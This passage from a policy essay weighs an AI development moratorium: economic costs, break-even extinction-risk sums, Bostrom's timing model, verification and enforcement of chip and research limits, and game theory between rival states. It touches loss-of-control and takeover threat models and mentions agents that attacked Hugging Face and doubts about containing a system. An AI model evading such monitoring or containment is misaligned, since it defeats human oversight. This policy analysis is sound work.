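A more ambitious version of the argument concerns the whole economy. Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth, with AI as the single exception. Some opponents, who compare a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, reply that this exception will become harder to defend as AI accounts for more of the growth. In simple economic models, AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth rates tenfold or more. If so, AI would eventually drive nearly all invention and improvement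 in living standards, and stopping it would resemble stopping technology as a whole.

The potential loss is large. Suppose the world economy, which now grows by about 3% a year, would grow by 30% with such AI. A one-year delay would then leave output about a fifth lower for as long as the fast growth lasted. But growth that fast would depend on AI replacing labour almost everywhere, including in manual work. The comparison with electricity also suits a ban on all AI better than a moratorium on new frontier models. A moratorium would be more like a rule against building power stations larger than the existing ones, under which electricians could still have wired every house.

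### What would wait and what would not

Most of the proposals would let companies keep selling the models they already have. Doctors, engineers and teachers could keep finding uses for them, and researchers could still train small models for particular jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

People who study the economics of a pause disagree about how much growth would continue during one. One view is that growth would still rise above 5% a year if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other machines. The opposing view is that a moratorium enforced by restricting chips would also slow robotics, since robot makers need chips for training and for the simulations that produce much of their training data. A rule aimed only at the largest training runs would slow robotics less, but the Sanders–Casar bill could slow it much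 more because, according to its summary, it covers any system matching human performance.

A moratorium would delay the benefits that need better models than today's, including the biggest ones that enthusiasts promise, such as a cure for ageing. Campaigners most fear these same future models, so it is difficult to delay the danger without also delaying those benefits.

The slow pace of medicine does not necessarily make a delay less harmful. If a drug needs ten years of trials and AI discovers it a year later, patients get it a year later. The delay matters less where something else limits progress. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, for example, a better model may only add to the number waiting for trials.

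### The break-even sum

Suppose that a moratorium delays, by one year, an AI system that would prevent a fraction *f* of all deaths. If D people die each year, the delay costs *f*D lives. Suppose the moratorium also lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp. With N people alive, that saves Δp × N lives on average. The two are equal when

Δp = *f*D/N.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, according to rounded United Nations figures. If AI would prevent every death (*f* = 1), a one-year delay must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as it loses. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the required fall is half as large. The table shows the required fall, in percentage points, for delays of different lengths.

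| Share of deaths AI would prevent | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Half | 0.37 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| One in ten | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| One in a hundred | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The values of *f* are assumptions, because nobody knows how many deaths a system that does not exist would prevent. The top row would require an end to accidents and murders as well as disease. Even the third row, six million lives saved a year, would be an extraordinary achievement. The calculation should count only deaths that new frontier models would prevent and that existing models or ordinary medical research could not.

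At present rates, about 600 million people will die in the next decade from all causes. Opponents of a pause have suggested that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. That estimate is too high even if AI would prevent every death.

Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends mostly on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. For a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, roughly the minimum Hubinger gave, a year's moratorium would be justified even in the top row if it removed about a fourteenth of the danger. If the person puts the chance at 0.1%, even removing all of the danger would not justify the year, unless new models would prevent fewer than about one death in seven.

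### Changing the assumptions

Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for a moratorium only if the medical benefits of AI are fairly modest. Most people who die are old, so saving them might add relatively few years. If AI gave each person it saved another ten years, while extinction would take forty from the average person, the break-even fall in risk would drop from 0.73 to about 0.18 percentage points. But if AI could reverse ageing, an 80-year-old who died during the moratorium would lose as much as a child, and the figure would return to 0.73.

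Counting future generations changes the answer far more, because extinction, unlike a delay, would prevent them from being born. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at its present size, with lives of about 80 years, that adds roughly 100 billion people to N and lowers the break-even figure to about 0.05 points. Bostrom himself went much further in a 2013 paper, quoted by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom in *Full speed ahead!*, where he valued a cut in extinction risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. On that valuation, almost any measurable gain in safety would justify a year's delay.

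*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this reasoning to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* and objects to the special moral weight it gives to human extinction. Some opponents of a pause add that the future would not be empty if AI systems replaced humanity and had lives worth living, though most people would probably not find this reassuring. Someone who agrees with these opponents has less reason to accept large losses now for the sake of human descendants.

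The calculation so far assumes that the delay lowers the risk. If developers stop for a year, learn nothing and then resume, Δp is zero and lives are lost to the delay without any reduction in risk. Waiting also has dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the hazard of later development from the hazard of staying with the systems a laboratory already has. An extra month of research makes later development safer but prolongs exposure to the present systems. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from existing models, so a ban on new training would not have stopped them.

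AI might also reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. If it would remove a yearly chance *c* of extinction from those causes, the condition becomes

Δp = *f*D/N + *c*.

If we also assume that *c* is 0.1 percentage points, the top figure for a one-year delay rises from 0.73 to 0.83. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the first term shrinks almost to nothing but *c* stays the same size, because extinction from a pandemic would be as final as extinction from AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) explores this trade-off with a model in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportion by which safety work cuts AI risk each year exceeds the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

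This argument against a moratorium is weaker because AI is not sure to lower the other risks. Bostrom points out that systems just short of superintelligence could raise them, by helping more people make biological weapons or by provoking a major war. A moratorium would avoid that danger if it began before such systems existed, but would prolong it if it began just after they appeared.

### Bostrom's model of timing

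The break-even calculation takes the length of a delay as given. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what length would be best. He counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work, which is striking because his earlier writing did so much to make them central to the debate. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without an operation.

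He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

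(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three.

The timing model adds the possibility of waiting while safety improves. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is p₀e^(−rt). Maximising expected years of life gives the best launch time:

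t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, launching at that point still carries about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
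| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting reduces the risk so little, while very fast progress calls for only a short wait because researchers soon make the system safe enough to launch.

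Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, the best launch date is generally later. With a 50% initial risk and only 1% progress a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Making life after the launch twice as good moves the date earlier again. Adding some risk aversion, so that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fortieth, lengthens most waits, but not dramatically.

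The assumed death rate matters more, though it is less visible. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 to match the average years people have left, so 2.5% of the population dies in each year of waiting. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people are far from old age. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay more than threefold. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate in the same formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, or a little less as today's population ages. The risk remaining at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. So even if we give future generations no weight, the case for hurrying is a good deal weaker than it looks in the table.

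The case against a long delay weakens further if people care even slightly about their descendants. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years, and many grew by ten to twenty. With a 20% initial risk and 10% progress, people would wait eleven years instead of eight months and could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

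Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a superintelligent system is ready, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of phase 2, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help them, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, phase 1 lasts five years and researchers remove 5% of the risk each year. In phase 2, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for another year and 5% for several years after that. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If somebody could also shorten phase 1, the best plan would be to skip it entirely and still pause for 1.3 years.

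Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach is nearly the opposite of a moratorium on today's frontier training, and closer to OpenAI's proposal to require safeguards at each new threshold. It assumes that the finished system is by far the best thing to study. If Amodei is right that current models already offer plenty to learn from, earlier pauses would be more useful. A late pause also requires developers to recognise the right moment and to keep the system contained while they study it, and the July incident gives reason to doubt that they can do either.

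Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by becoming permanent. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was less careful with Bostrom's conclusions. He introduced the paper in his newsletter in February with a headline ending "so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit

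A heart surgery patient chooses whether to accept the risk and gains if the operation succeeds, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody. Haggstrom objects forcefully that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He gives no survey figures to support that guess, but it seems reasonable.

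Bostrom's first test uses average life expectancy, so it doesn't account for who gains the extra years. Suppose that only one person in ten received the life-extending treatments and everyone else still had 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so a launch could pass the test with up to a 77% chance of killing everyone. Nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra life. Several readers of the paper raised the problem of access, which Bostrom's models leave out by assuming that everyone gets the same long life.

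Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst off should launch advanced AI sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. This challenges the view that haste is a project of the rich, and it follows if the resulting medical treatments reach those groups. In reply to critics, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

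Age alone can lead people to prefer different launch dates. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should accept a launch with a risk as high as 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that, in the model, everyone would have after a launch. She therefore gains nothing from an earlier launch, and should prefer to wait as long as she stays young and the risk keeps falling.

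## Whether a moratorium could be checked and enforced

A delay lowers the risk from AI only if development stops. If one company or country carried on in secret, everyone else would give up the benefits of new models and still face the danger. Within one country, enforcement would be fairly ordinary, since a government can license data centres, demand records and send in inspectors. An agreement between rival countries is harder because each government would want proof that the other was complying and would assume it had good reasons to cheat.

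Proof of compliance with a moratorium would have to cover chips, data centres, training runs and research on better algorithms. Chips are the easiest to observe, and research is by far the hardest.

### What inspectors could observe

Only a few companies can make cutting-edge AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already on the market are harder to trace, since owners can resell them or rent them out, and a few servers fit in a small room. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei supports a bill that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, and lawmakers are negotiating whether to add it to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026.

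Large data centres are hard to hide because a frontier training cluster can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its buildings and substations. But smaller sites are easy to miss, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several of them. Partly for these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

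It is harder still to tell what a data centre is doing. Engineers can use the same chips to train a model or to run a finished one (inference), and the building looks the same from outside either way. Inspectors could measure the building's power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would reveal a training run that a well-resourced state wanted to hide. Inspectors would learn more with access to the building, and still more with temporary access to the code.

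Research leaves the least evidence, because an improved algorithm is an idea and some lines of code, which one person can keep on a laptop. Inspectors cannot count ideas as they would count chips, though they can watch researchers, their employers and some of the computers used for experiments.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

One of the most detailed plans for enforcing a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty to show what the prohibition demanded in the October 2025 statement might look like in practice. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that could later admit other states. A technical body would coordinate inspections,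 and both countries could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

The agreement would first prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took about four and five times as much compute as the upper limit, respectively. People could keep using them, because the limit applies only to new training. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they would let the parties change it later.

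The members would then have to find the world's existing AI chips. They would combine mandatory reports from owners with sales records, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips, which would be easier. New chips will soon outnumber existing ones, but a hidden cluster would be just as dangerous after the declared clusters had grown.

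Next, owners would have to move any large collection of chips into a monitored facility. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI), or the equivalent in other chips, together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers might get half of that in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10²².

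Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were training new models or running existing ones. At first, they would need continuing physical access. Meanwhile, the members would develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which could allow the chips to be used for more purposes with fewer inspections.

The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify, but it would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

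Countries outside the agreement would face increasing pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined. It would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to those that refused, and then impose sanctions. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. That phrase could cover sabotage or military force, but the threat would deter a determined government only if members seemed willing to carry it out.

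Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan does not exist, and they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. But the plan becomes less effective if governments wait. Restricting training is enough only while no existing model is dangerous to run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments also have to monitor inference, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up the creation of its successors, inspectors might now have to monitor what existing models are working on, as well as the training of new ones.

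### Why chip limits need research limits

The ban on research is the most unusual part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. They cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same job in the same time will take about 33,000 chips next year, 400 after five years and 15 after eight. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 chips without inspection. The compute thresholds would become outdated even sooner. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in just over four years, so anyone could then train it without approval.

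Regulators could lower the limits each year to keep up, but each cut would leave them more and smaller sites to inspect. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

Progress could also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Regulators might have little warning of another such discovery. An approach quite different from today's might also need far fewer chips, which would make the thresholds nearly useless.

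On the other hand, the threefold trend comes from years when companies spent heavily on research and could test ideas on huge clusters. Scher reports that practitioners see many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important innovations bring different gains at different scales. A moratorium would stop the large experiments, so progress would probably slow even without a ban on research.

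The research rules could be useful without working perfectly. With no slowing of efficiency improvements, it would take a little less than eight years before 16 chips could do the 100,000-chip job. If the rules slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take about 21 years, and at 20% a year, nearly 48. Chip controls alone could be enough for a pause of two or three years, but a pause lasting decades would depend heavily on the research rules, which are much harder to check.

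### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification methods, published in November 2024, covers how to find chips, check that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm the results when one country tests another's models. They assume that any cheater would be a capable state and that governments badly want the agreement to work.

Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology either. But inspections require a government to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings, so researchers would like chips to transmit information about themselves. For example, servers around the world could send signals to a chip and work out roughly where it is from how quickly it replies. The chip would sign each reply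 with a secret digital key, but current chips may not protect that key well enough against a hostile state.

Checking what the chips are doing needs more work. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre records every job its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to confirm the record, then check that the unrecorded chip hours are too few for a forbidden training run. They have to rerun the jobs on computers that both countries trust with their secrets, and no such facility exists. Another method would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

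They are most hopeful about a simpler idea, restricting the connections between groups of chips. Training depends on fast links between chips, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text, which slow links can carry. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but very slow links to the outside could still serve customers, but it would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not have to see any code.

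Secure areas on a chip could let inspectors run an agreed test on another country's model without seeing its weights, and could help confirm that they were testing the right model. But the tests are still immature, so inspectors might get an authentic result and still learn little about how dangerous the model is.

The vast majority of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed needed years of research and development. They still judged that verification was probably feasible even at short notice, provided that governments accepted intrusive inspections in place of the missing technology. That technology was still unfinished two years later, in August 2026, when Fist, Khan and colleagues asked the US government in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* to speed up its development for agreements between parties that distrust each other. MIRI, which wants a halt, produces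 much of the research in this field, so its admissions about what does not yet work deserve more weight than its optimism.

### Checking work that leaves little trace

Scher's 2026 paper discusses the research ban, the hardest part of the draft agreement. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Most people don't own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

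Scher therefore looks for people as well as machines. Estimates of how many people are relevant range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Most would probably stop if the work became illegal, since investors would leave and a conviction might mean prison. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

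To detect the rest, Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups.

The first group is for finding secret projects. It includes rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work, sting operations and international search warrants. Many of these have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none has ever done so. If governments are too cautious to use this right, it may not do much to deter cheating.

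The second and largest group applies to organisations already known to have the necessary skills, such as today's AI companies. Auditors would work inside them permanently, as inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a small step in this direction. Companies would also register research plans, and an AI system would read their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would first have to make sure the system saw all the code and could not be fooled.

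Another check in this group compares a model's performance with the training its company declared. If the model performs better than that training can explain, somebody may have found a better algorithm. The perplexity figures that OpenAI wants companies to publish could help, although they wouldn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. The check would also miss an algorithm that its owner hadn't used yet.

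The third group is checks on declared chips, such as examining training code for new methods. The last group is meant to stop the spread of AI systems that can do research and the algorithms behind them. Scher admits that some of the 28 measures are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. For example, the list includes lie detectors, though scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening staff.

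If AI systems did the research, inspectors could monitor them far more intrusively than human researchers, with fewer legal or moral objections. But anyone can copy software, and a small model running on a home computer would be very hard to find. The plan to watch a limited number of experts therefore works best while most of the research still needs humans.

Together these measures could make secret research risky, slow and hard to staff. They could not show that nobody was doing it.

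### Breakout time and the five-year pause

Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for others to respond. How early depends on breakout time, the time a party secretly breaking an agreement would need to reach a forbidden capability. The draft agreement lets countries keep their chips to run existing models, so a country that cheated would already have hardware. Scher and colleagues note that if all countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version because it preserves the benefits of current AI.

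The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens to breakout time while both sides obey. In his main example one country is six months ahead when both stop, and the other later resumes in secret. The cheat advances by its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying the leader's methods, which closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month. If these numbers stay constant, it catches up after

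T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/*a*)

months. Copying slows down as the gap narrows, so the cheat needs about 12 months to close a six-month lead.

But *a* grows during the pause, because the agreement stops training while both countries keep installing chips for permitted uses. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity therefore doubles every year. A country that complies for a year before cheating has far more chips to use than if it had cheated at the start, so it catches up sooner, even though neither side's best model has changed.

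A shorter breakout time means that inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Gan puts numbers on this with a simple game. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they miss it until too late is e^(−*m*T). Cheating does not pay if

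3.2e^(−*m*T) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*m*T)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *m*T must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay more than that. The agreement can therefore hold only while T is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the 1.5 gained? |
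|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Until then, the monitoring is only just good enough to make cheating unattractive, and would catch about 32% of cheats in time. A government that wanted to catch more would have to pay more, and the agreement would stop being worth its cost sooner.

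The date itself is not very reliable. Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, which determine the payoffs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A two-month delay in responding to cheating would shorten the agreement to 10.9 months. But whatever the exact payoffs, breakout time gets shorter as long as chips accumulate and nothing else changes.

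Gan's game also suggests that a moratorium may be harder to enforce if AI is very dangerous. The only punishment for cheating in the game is that the other country starts developing again too. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a government may prefer to keep waiting even after it has caught a cheat, and the cheat will know this. In Gan's scenario where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the threat is not believable until safety research has made a race less deadly, which takes about six months. By month 10.4, monitoring is already too expensive. An agreement of this kind would need some other punishment, such as sanctions or the destruction of the cheat's data centres.

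Gan presents his model as a test for "Plan A", a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. This 60-month pause would be more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. The model implies that one side would have reason to leave long before the end, unless monitoring became much cheaper or chips stopped accumulating.

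Plan A would affect this result in opposite directions by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Public research should make cheating easier to notice, but the plan would also remove the leader's head start, so a country that cheated would pull ahead at once. Gan finds that an agreement between two equally capable countries lasts 12.4 months if a cheating country needs to gain a year's worth of full-speed progress to win decisively, but cannot start at all if six months' worth is enough.

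Plan A also includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side could disable the computing power that the other had added since the deal began, through kill switches or by destroying data centres built in third countries. This might work better than a threat to resume racing. In terms of Gan's model, it would deprive a cheat of the extra chips that shorten breakout time, as long as the other side noticed the cheating and the switches worked. A limit on chip production would have a similar effect. If compute did not grow at all, breakout time in the main example would start at more than 12 months and would not shrink during the pause, though the public would have fewer chips to run the models it was allowed to use.

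### The surveillance objection

Some opponents think that enforcing a moratorium would restrict liberty to an unacceptable degree. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

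The objection seems exaggerated when applied to Hendrycks's proposal. He would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. The largest training runs take place in a small number of very large data centers, using chips from a few manufacturers. A government could monitor those sites without reading anybody's messages, and would need less information about the average citizen than a tax office has.

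The MIRI draft goes much further. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To guard against abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

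The comparison with a superintelligent dictatorship will persuade only those who think one is likely. Pointing to existing surveillance does little to answer Hodak, who objects to adding more. The nuclear precedent is better, but nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large plants, while some of the research MIRI would ban needs only a few servers.

Researchers could face severe surveillance. Scher's list includes monitoring software on their work computers, interviews about what they have been doing, and sting operations to see whether they would join an illegal project. The tens of thousands of people affected are a tiny part of the population, but many would have done nothing wrong, and the group would grow if governments extended the ban to other approaches to AI.

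Hodak's objection also becomes stronger as algorithms improve. Hendrycks's pause would be fairly easy to police in its first year. But if research continued freely and compute requirements kept falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to move from giant data centres to university clusters, then to small businesses and eventually to home computers. A government that wanted a long moratorium without monitoring the public would have to closely monitor researchers.

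## Whether rival states would agree and keep to it

A common argument against a moratorium is that rival states have no reason to sign one, even if inspectors could help to show whether they were keeping it. On this argument, each state gains by continuing, even if everyone would be better off if all stopped, and a state that stops alone falls behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

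The argument that rival states would not keep to a moratorium makes two claims. The first is that a state loses out if it stops while its rival continues. This is usually true, and it counts against stopping alone. The second is that a state does better by continuing even when its rival has stopped. A joint moratorium is unstable only if the second claim is also true, because each side would then want to break the agreement while the other kept to it.

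### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to stop or continue developing frontier AI. A state that continues alone wins a decisive lead, worth 10, and its rival gets nothing. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning that lead, worth 5 on average. If both stop, they keep the current balance of power and get the benefits of safer AI later, worth 6 to each. These values are invented. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

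| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B stops, A gets 10 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A should therefore continue whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore get 5, when each would have got 6 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

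So far, the AI itself is perfectly safe. Now suppose that the winner might lose control of it, which would leave both states with −20. Let *p* be the chance of this when one state develops AI alone. If both race, they cut corners and the chance rises by half, to 1.5*p*. The average payoffs become:

- 6 for each state if both stop
- 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p* for a state that continues alone
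- −20*p* for a state that stops alone
- 5(1 − 1.5*p*) − 20(1.5*p*) = 5 − 37.5*p* for each state if both continue

| Value of *p* | Both stop | Continue alone | Stop alone | Both continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 5% | 6 | 8.5 | −1 | 3.1 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 | Do the same as the rival |
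| 40% | 6 | −2 | −8 | −10 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

Once *p* passes 13.3%, a state no longer gains by continuing after its rival has stopped. It should stop even if the rival continues only when *p* is above 28.6%. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game. Both would like to stop, and neither would want to cheat if it trusted the other, but either might continue for fear that the other will.

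How much trust they need depends on the danger. If *p* is 20% and A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, stopping is better for A when

6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) > 4*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above 43%. If *p* is 15%, A must be at least 83% sure of B. If *p* is 25%, 15% is enough.

A's decision also depends on what B believes. Suppose A puts *p* at 20% but B puts it at 5%. B will continue whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will continue too. One government that thinks the risk is low is therefore enough to start a race that the other would rather avoid. Inspections can reassure A that B has stopped, but they don't give B a reason to stop. Persuading B would take evidence of danger that both governments see and accept, and each would have to know that the other had accepted it.

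The last row of the table depends on the assumption that a race is more dangerous than one state working alone. Without that assumption, A could not reduce the danger by stopping while B continued, and A would do better to continue whenever *p* was below 100%.

### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel and colleagues study the same problem with a more general model. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. But the paper includes its equations, so anyone can check how the results depend on the assumptions.

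In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. Four variables affect the choice:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely. A C of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
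- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, even a large advantage does not guarantee victory.

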